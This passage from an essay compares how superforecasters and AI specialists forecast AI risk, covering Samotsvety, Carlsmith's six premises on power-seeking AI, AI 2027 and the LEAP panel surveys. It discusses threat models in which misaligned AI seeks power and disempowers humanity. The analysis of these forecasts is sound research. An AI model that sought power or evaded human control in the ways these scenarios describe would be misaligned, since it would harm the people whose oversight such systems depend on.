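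People can admit that their standard might be wrong without adopting the other side's. Suppose Ana and Ben each come to think it equally likely that her estimate or his is right. They still put the chance of the essay at 90% if the danger is real. For the chance if it isn't, they should now average her 9% and his 75%, which gives 42%. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 42, or about 2.1, and both end up at about 2.1%. Ben's forecast has less than doubled, while Ana's has fallen by more than three-quarters. With these numbers, doubt about whose standard is right leaves both of them closer to the forecast of Ben, who discounted the essay, because even a 50% chance that persuasive essays are easy to produce makes finding one much weaker evidence of danger.

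### How a first opinion protects itself

Inherited standards are hard to correct partly because they affect how people treat later evidence. Suppose two equally reliable authorities contradict each other. Someone who believes the first one they consult and dismisses the second as misleading would have reached the opposite opinion by consulting them in the other order. Kelly argues that the order in which people meet the same evidence can't make such a difference to what they should believe, so dismissing evidence in this way is unreasonable. A superforecaster who read the AI safety literature only after years of forecasting tournaments, and a specialist who did the reverse, should each ask whether they would hold the other's opinion if they had followed the other's career.

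Kelly thinks the case is different when people respond to unwelcome evidence by examining it more closely. He imagines a man who doesn't believe in immortal souls and hears Socrates argue for them. If the man says the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But his disbelief might instead make him examine the argument so closely that he finds it uses one word in two senses. He then rejects the argument because of that flaw, which is as good a reason as it would be if a believer had found it.

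By this standard, the superforecaster who argued in 2023 that engineers build a preference for simple solutions into AI systems made a more respectable argument than one who only said that such theories usually fail. Likewise, a specialist makes a better argument by identifying which of the causes behind a base rate has changed than by saying that AI is unprecedented.

Close scrutiny is still a problem when people apply it to only one side. They find more flaws in evidence they dislike and think of more rival explanations for it, so over time they collect a lopsided set of objections. Kelly doesn't blame people who don't know this is happening, but he thinks those who do know should be less confident in the beliefs it has favored. Superforecasters take courses on cognitive bias, and many AI safety researchers learned to argue on a forum devoted to it, so very few people in this dispute can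 say they didn't know.

### What would earn a discount

People are justified in discounting a piece of evidence only if they have a record with that kind of evidence, on that kind of question, over that length of time. Suppose a doctor has followed up several hundred knee scans and found that an apparent tear usually causes no trouble within a year. That record justifies discounting the next such scan, but not discounting a brain scan or predicting that the knee will last another thirty years.

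Superforecasters have a record of using base rates successfully on political and economic questions, mostly over periods of less than two years. To justify ignoring the specialists, they would need a record showing how lengthy theoretical arguments about new technology have fared over decades. Success with one kind of evidence doesn't show that another kind is worthless. In the one year when the Good Judgment Project taught causal reasoning separately, it helped about as much as training in base rates. Specialists who have correctly predicted how AI systems behave have a record of using mechanistic arguments about AI successfully, but only over a few years and not on the fate of civilisation. They have no record showing that base rates fail when a technology is new enough.

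Researchers could actually carry out the imaginary historian's study. They would have to choose technologies without regard to how they turned out, and search for forgotten warnings as well as famous ones, since people tend to remember warnings that came true or failed spectacularly. They would also have to collect theoretical arguments for safety, and have people who didn't know the outcomes judge how persuasive each argument was. This would produce a likelihood ratio that Ana and Ben could both use. But the ratio would come from smaller disasters, because no study can include human extinction, so the specialists could fairly ask whether arguments about smaller disasters are the right reference class.

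## Forecasters and specialists who do not fit the pattern

People who combine profession, method, community and conclusion in unusual ways can help show which of the four matters. Some competitive forecasters find AI alarming, some superforecasters have worked through a mechanistic argument step by step, and some computer scientists argue from how AI works that it will change things slowly.

These people are not a random sample. We know about most of them because they published their views, often because the views were surprising. If only 3% of a thousand skilled forecasters were alarmed about AI, there would still be thirty of them, enough to form a forecasting team and write several blogs. Such exceptions can show that forecasters don't all think alike, but they can't show how most forecasters think.

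### A forecasting team that took the danger seriously

Eli Lifland, Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin started Samotsvety as a team in a forecasting competition. They then invited people with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. A few members are also superforecasters. If success in competitive forecasting led people to build an identity around base rates, this group should have been hard to alarm about AI.

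The forecasters discussed a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which argues step by step that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism", but almost all the forecasters put the chance of AI doing this by 2070 at 5% or more.

Samotsvety (2022) later published the forecasts of eleven members. Their combined estimate was a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Individual forecasts ran from 3% to 91.5%. Even the lowest was about eight times the 0.38% chance of extinction that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, although a takeover needn't kill everyone.

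Lifland's way of combining the forecasts didn't produce the high figure. He dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds (the nth root of the product of n odds). For two forecasts of 5% and 50%, the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 19%, compared with 27.5% for an ordinary average.

A more serious worry is that the group leaned towards effective altruism, because some members had joined through social connections. Lifland therefore also calculated separate figures for the five who hadn't been highly engaged in that movement before they joined the group.

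| | All eleven | The five less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The five were at least as confident as the whole group that AGI would arrive this century, but they thought it less dangerous. This is what we would expect if effective altruism influenced people's beliefs about danger more than their beliefs about technology. However, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts, so each figure for the five came from only three people. Several of the five had become more involved in the movement since joining the group, so they weren't quite outsiders.

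The team's forecasts of when AGI would arrive were just as far from those of the tournament's superforecasters. In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The superforecasters had given about 1% and 21%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, while Samotsvety asked about a demanding version of the Turing test. The different wording is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap in the 2030 forecasts.

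Some Samotsvety members gave weight to a purely outside-view calculation, Laplace's rule of succession. If something hasn't happened in n years of trying, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, to 2023 makes n = 67, and the rule gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 28% chance by 2050. These figures depend on the starting year, but they are higher than the superforecasters' and lower than Samotsvety's. So the superforecasters' 1% must have come from something besides a count of past failures.

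Samotsvety wrote that it had moved overall from such priors towards "more direct considerations", such as how AI might progress year by year and whether a war over Taiwan would interrupt it. Its estimate of the chance of AGI rose at the same time. A few months earlier it had given a 32% chance by late 2042, and now its average date for a 50% chance was 2041. But the members had also spent more time thinking about AI and using the latest systems, so the new method may not have caused the rise. The group also warned that members who found AI interesting might have been more likely to take part, and that its track record came mostly from questions resolving within a year.

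### Two founders

Lifland went on to work full time on AI scenarios, and his forecasting record became a credential for that work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented him as a superforecaster who ranked first on RAND's forecasting initiative. By the identity explanation, he should have lost standing among forecasters or stopped thinking like one.

He did some research on AI robustness as an undergraduate, worked at a company that applied AI to reasoning, and then founded a forecasting startup. After leaving it, he opened a document called "Experiment: Becoming an AI Thinker". He told Ozzie Gooen in a recorded interview that he was already convinced by then that AI was the most important cause to work on. He and Yagudin went through Carlsmith's report only after that, talking several times a week for at least two months. He estimated a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe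 from misaligned AI by 2070. The report therefore can't have first interested him in the danger, though he thinks that having the arguments spelled out made him move into AI work sooner.

Eli Lifland later wrote the first draft of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), he says he came to specialise in the team's forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards. This is inside-view work, but he did it with a forecaster's caution. The team's model predicted AI that could outperform the best human coders by December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he assumed the model contained mistakes he hadn't found. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he writes that the later date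 now looks more accurate and that he still adjusts for unknown errors, though by less.

In 2022 he ranked the AI risk forecasts he would defer to, and his ranking rewards judgement and effort rather than a way of reasoning. He put people with good judgement who had spent a great deal of time on the question first, then Samotsvety, then superforecasters. He gave surveys of AI researchers little weight because he thought most researchers didn't regard forecasting powerful AI as their job. He acknowledged that the ranking favours his own team.

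Sempere founded the same team and came to a different view. In an essay about his doubts, he agreed that AI was an important danger but thought an estimate of a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes was probably wrong. Like the superforecasters, he distrusted long arguments built on vague concepts, and a debate in which most of the effort goes into arguing for alarm.

He had also felt social pressure within the community to accept that breaking the risk into steps biases estimates downwards, when he would have preferred to give that claim some weight and keep some doubt. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI, which he took as a sign of social incentives. He had been involved in a rationality camp, and he thought that taking people away from their normal lives makes them easier to persuade of anything, true or false. Sempere (2025)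 wrote more bluntly that some people badly want particular AI threats to be real and "kind of bend evidence to fit their notions".

This testimony supports the identity explanation and comes from someone who knew the community well, but he warned readers that he was partly reacting to a bad experience with one part of it. He also wondered whether he had made himself unable to respond to other people's arguments about AI, which is the risk of discounting arguments by kind instead of judging each one.

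He put the chance of doom at around 10%. That makes him a skeptic by Samotsvety's standards, but his estimate is about a hundred times the median skeptic's starting forecast in the 2023 project and almost high enough for the concerned group. Two founders who had shared a team, much of their reading and many acquaintances gave estimates that differed by a factor of three or four. Each of them disagreed far more with some superforecasters.

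### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's six premises

With funding from Open Philanthropy, Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the same Carlsmith report. This was a fairer test of how they treat mechanistic arguments than the 2022 tournament, because each reviewer had to respond to one particular argument. The reviewers included people with and without AI expertise. They first wrote reviews and made forecasts alone, and could then challenge one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. They last updated their forecasts in May 2023.

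The report breaks its conclusion into six premises, each assuming the ones before it. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (1), and will have strong incentives to do so (2). Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building attractive systems that do (3). Some systems will seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (4), this will grow until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered (5), and that will be an existential catastrophe (6). Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares the reviewers' median answers with his own original answers.

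| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

These superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which are the ones most directly about AI. Their answers to those three multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If they had also accepted his figures for the last three, their final estimate would have been about 10%, double his own. Forecasters who discounted mechanistic arguments in general should have been doubtful about all six premises.

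The superforecasters' last three answers multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith's. The biggest difference is over whether a very costly failure would grow into the loss of human control. History seems somewhat reassuring here, since societies have recovered from many disasters. So the superforecasters mostly rejected premises about how the world would respond to dangerous AI, while accepting that people would probably build it. The 2023 skeptics also had high expectations for AI but thought catastrophe unlikely. The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, as Carlsmith notes, but replacing the superforecasters' answer to it with his would still leave their overall estimate at about 0.5%, a tenth of his.

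The survey also asked the reviewers whether multiplying six probabilities gave them a different answer from estimating the risk directly. Multiplying their medians gives only 0.2%, a fifth of their overall forecast of 1%. The product of separate medians doesn't have to match the overall forecast, but the gap is in the direction that critics of such lists of steps predict. Lifland, a competitive forecaster, is one of those critics. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects to the report's default-success framing, much as the concerned specialists of 2023 did.

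Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, doubted that superforecasters' records carried over to such distant questions, and had already taken into account that other thoughtful people were less worried. But he reasoned that he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had been more worried than he was, so he had to become somewhat less confident when they weren't. He also counted the expectations of financial markets and economists as outside-view evidence against his position.

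He also suggested that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they weigh them. If so, months of written debate would convey little of what they know. A specialist would see forecasters who couldn't defend their forecasts but wouldn't change them, and might well conclude that they were protecting an identity.

### Specialists who expect slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are AI specialists who argue mainly from mechanisms, and their essay *AI as Normal Technology* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from *AI 2027*, which came out in the same month. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a technology and reorganise around it. They also doubt that AI could become superintelligent by improving its own design, since they expect the main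 obstacles to lie outside the software, for instance in the need to learn from real-world use.

The comparison with electricity is a reference class, but the explanation of why adoption is slow is a mechanism. A specialist loyal to mechanistic arguments should take that explanation as seriously as an argument for danger. The *AI 2027* team debated Kapoor and Narayanan several times. Its main answer, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, was that within two to ten years AI would start improving itself and make their calculations irrelevant. The team called this disagreement "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wrote in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

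The two sides still agreed on more than expected. In July 2025, Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until it represented their views.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides expected AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything at least as well as people, and faster and cheaper. They thought AI might beat experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep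 it away from critical systems. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, since Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

They even made the same mistake. The statement predicts that AI won't yet be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 already make that prediction look much too cautious.

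Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the normal-technology view would have failed if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. They and their opponents still disagreed about causes. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other safeguards could manage AI that wasn't aligned, while *AI 2027* expected those safeguards to fail once AI became superhuman. The two sides also disagreed about how far high test scores meant that AI could do real jobs. Both were known for a famous title, which gave them a reputational reason to exaggerate their differences, but they published their agreements instead. People committed to a conclusion can evidently do this when someone asks them to look for common ground, but their example is weaker evidence of how such people behave the rest of the time.

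### The wider profession

AI researchers in general are as divided as these two camps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

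On one version, about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. These two figures imply a wide spread. Half the respondents answered 5% or less, so they can have contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have averaged at least 27%. Members of one profession, who know roughly the same things about how AI works, therefore included many people close to the concerned group of 2023 and many far below it. (Two of the 2023 skeptics were themselves domain experts.)

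Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought they assumed a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many unworried researchers did the same, the survey would exaggerate the profession's concern. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. However, only 15% of the people she contacted took part, and we don't know how the rest would have answered.

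A larger survey from University College London seems to contradict hers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says that when over 4,000 researchers were asked what worried them, their answers were very different from the warnings in the headlines. But someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely and more immediate. Opinion may also have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though people can favour this for reasons other than fear of extinction.

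### Method, community or prior interest

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed models of when transformative AI would arrive and found that inside-view models gave earlier dates than outside-view ones. Formulas aren't subject to social pressure, so method evidently makes some difference on its own. But method can't fully explain people's conclusions, because Narayanan and Kapoor reason about mechanisms and expect slow change, and the superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's premises still ended at 1%.

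If community drives the conclusion instead, people with similar skills who read the same material should reach different conclusions in different communities. Samotsvety and Good Judgment's reviewers come close to that comparison, since both groups were strong generalist forecasters who studied Carlsmith's report. Most of Samotsvety put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more, while the reviewers' medians imply about 0.5%. Samotsvety's less engaged members gave lower figures, which also fits this explanation. But forecasts within that small team ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so membership can't have determined anyone's number.

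The third possibility is that an earlier interest in AI leads people both to the arguments and to the community. Lifland's career fits this best, since he cared about AI before he studied the report and before most of his colleagues did. Grace's survey partly tests this possibility. Among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, the median risk estimate was also 5%, so people can give a substantial estimate without being interested in the question. But people who have barely considered a question may choose 5% because it is a convenient round number, and the result doesn't explain why some who do become interested go on to estimate 30%.

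Community and prior interest are the hardest to separate, because people interested in AI risk tend to seek out others who share that interest. Some of Samotsvety's members became more interested in AI risk by forecasting with the team, which suggests that a group can also influence its members. Researchers could measure this influence by recording superforecasters' estimates, having them all study the same report for two months, and randomly assigning them to discussion groups with or without members who were already worried.

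## How the forecasts fared and moved as AI advanced

The 2022 tournament asked about the near future as well as 2100, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on these questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

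### Surprised by AI, disappointed by hydrogen

The equal scores hide a difference on AI. Three questions asked how well AI systems would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

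| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes were unlikely, but the superforecasters were further off. Each result favours trusting the experts over the superforecasters about AI benchmarks, with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be very strong evidence if the results were independent. They weren't, because the same advance in language models led to all four, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than any one of them.

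Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Nobody could have predicted from that tendency alone where they would be more accurate than the experts.

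The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Members of the educated public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

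The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change must have failed badly. So the scores are stronger evidence against the status-quo prior, at least for AI, than against the outside view, since extending a trend is also a way of forecasting from the past. The experts' lead on AI doesn't show that mechanistic arguments work, because the experts may have understood why language models would improve, or may just have looked at more graphs.

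### Why accuracy in 2025 says little about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore gave no reason to trust one side's view of AI risk over the other's.

A real relationship could be hard to detect in data like these. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and it weakens whatever correlation exists:

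observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. If reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a group of 169 people.

Better data on 2025 would not help much, because both sides expected humanity to survive until then. Humanity's survival so far is almost equally likely whether the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.1% or 25%. To learn more, FRI would need questions on which worried and unworried people make different predictions about the next few years. Its 2023 participants spent weeks looking for such questions and found none that would resolve much of the disagreement.

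The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### The same people, nine months later

In 2025 FRI began a project better suited to measuring how forecasts change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public about what AI will do and how it will affect society. FRI calls the panel LEAP and each survey a wave.

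In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. FRI repeated the question in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the average expected levels of people who answered both times:

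| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups halved. In 2025, the level that superforecasters most often thought likeliest was credit cards. In 2026 it was electricity. Most individuals moved little: 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. (The averages also treat the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, which is a lot to ask of any scale.)

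On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the hours they take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

The panel also considered AGI, defined here as AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median superforecaster expected this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. That assumption makes both dates earlier. On the same assumption, the experts put the chance at 75% by 2065.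 Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, their even-odds date is closer to 2057.

Questions about what panellists will later agree on are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report mistakenly treated predictions of how the panel would later describe AI progress as probabilities of the progress itself, and the institute revised the report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected.

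### Still too slow

Like the tournament's forecasts, the panel's have underestimated AI progress. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That meant solving only five of the test's 15 problems, but it still happened about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

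In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its predictions and his own with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did better but also underestimated it, and that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. His own forecasts were bolder than most, but he still predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

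Specialists did no better on the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had also included a question about this, and Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Knowing how AI systems worked had evidently not helped many researchers predict what the systems would soon be able to do.

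Todd had also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Forecasts of slow change have been inaccurate about AI's capabilities but, so far, fairly accurate about its effect on the overall economy.

### Does the movement count against identity?

Superforecasters revised their forecasts further than the experts did in response to news about AI. If they had built an identity around expecting slow change, they should have resisted that news more than the experts. A defender of the identity explanation could answer that superforecasters' norms require them to revise their forecasts, so their identity helped them move. That may be true, but an explanation that fits both resisting the news and responding to it isn't much use until someone says in advance which to expect.

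Another explanation is that the superforecasters started lower and had further to rise. This can't be the whole explanation, because the public started lower still and hardly moved. Superforecasters must have been paying more attention to AI than the public, or have been readier to revise their forecasts in response to what they learned, or both.

The panel's makeup explains part of the experts' agreement with the superforecasters. The 277 experts who answered the second wave included 60 economists, 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. They are a much broader group than the AI experts of 2022, and broader still than the specialists of 2023, whom FRI recruited because they were worried about AI, so we should expect them to start closer to the superforecasters. But a change in who answered doesn't explain the later rise, because FRI compared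 each person's two answers.

The most important qualification is that the panel hasn't tested whether superforecasters discount mechanistic arguments simply for being mechanistic. Between the two surveys, panellists saw AI systems score higher on tests, complete longer tasks and earn more money. These are measurements, and many of them form a trend, so a superforecaster devoted to base rates can accept them without giving mechanistic arguments any more weight. The results do show that superforecasters as a group didn't cling to their usual answer when data of a kind they trust pointed the other way.

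Forecasters can also agree on a number but disagree about the reasons. In the fourth wave, superforecasters expected the world's largest data centres to have 86 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and experts expected 92, a difference that was not statistically significant. Panellists' written explanations differed much more. Some thought the boom was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues enormously.

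### What AI can do and what it will do to us

Much of the remaining disagreement is about AI's consequences. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among experts alone. They disagreed about AI's effects on the economy mainly because they had different expectations of what highly capable AI would do, and less because of how soon they expected it.

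In the tenth LEAP wave, run in June and July 2026, panellists forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths if progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected rapid progress to save lives, but their two forecasts were closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. So even when told to assume rapid progress, superforecasters expected it to have a smaller effect on these deaths than experts did.

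This is the same status-quo prior applied to a good outcome, which suggests that superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe aren't just a refusal to think about frightening things. Forecasters of every kind gave the usual reasons for doubt, such as poverty and weak health systems, which AI can't remove by inventing a drug.

Some people on the specialists' side now think their methods work less well for predicting AI's consequences than its technical progress. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good forecasting records on AI earned them by taking straight lines on graphs seriously and by reasoning about how systems might become misaligned. Nardo reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and finds that the technical predictions mostly hold up but the political and cultural ones mostly don't. Nardo thinks that politics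 and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that they are much harder to predict.

That is awkward for both groups, because the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 depends on the capabilities and goals of AI systems and on how companies and governments respond. Specialists have the better record on AI systems, but nobody has a strong record on those responses.

### Harm on two scales

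In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

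Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this sort of harm. Their forecast of 70% would be hard to reconcile with an identity built on saying that AI is safe. But accidents on this scale happen regularly with other technologies, so anyone who uses base rates would expect AI to cause one eventually. Most of the original dispute was about whether AI could cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. That is about 800 million people, some 16 million times as many as in an accident that kills 50.

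The same wave included a question about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. FRI's published summaries give median forecasts of AI catastrophe only for the experts, so they don't show whether superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on this question. The table compares the experts' figures with those from the 2022 tournament and some more recent forecasts by AI models.

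| Chance that AI causes the death of over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel's experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel's experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel's experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

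The lower figures are more likely to come from FRI asking different people than from experts becoming less worried since 2022 and moving towards the superforecasters. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, while the panel has hundreds of experts, many of them economists and policy researchers. It would also be strange for experts to have become less worried, since AI advanced faster in those four years than almost all of them expected.

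The conditional figures show why opinions about AI capabilities can change without much change in forecasts of catastrophe. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A forecaster who accepts those figures and shifts 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise their forecast of catastrophe by 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 percentage points. A forecaster who puts the two risks at 0.1% and 0.5% would raise theirs by only 0.08 points after the same shift. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

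The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced a dashboard of forecasts by leading AI models. The models face no pressure from colleagues, but they learned from text that both camps wrote, so their figures may not be neutral. Their forecasts also differ, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Neither the models nor human forecasters have been tested on anything like this.

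### Epidemics

Superforecasters and specialists agree more closely about the danger that AI could help people start an epidemic. FRI surveyed both groups about this in 2025. The median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level after 2030, but testers found that one had already done so in the spring of 2025.

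The two groups probably disagree less about AI-enabled epidemics because there is a long record of epidemics, laboratory accidents and attempts to use germs as weapons. The mechanism is also simple. Someone who wants to cause harm gets a skill they lack from an AI system, so forecasters don't have to judge what goals the system would have. We would expect closer agreement if both groups respond to good evidence, but also if each accepts only its preferred kind, since both kinds are available here. The agreement does count against the idea that superforecasters dismiss all AI dangers.

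### The skeptics' condition and the events of 2026

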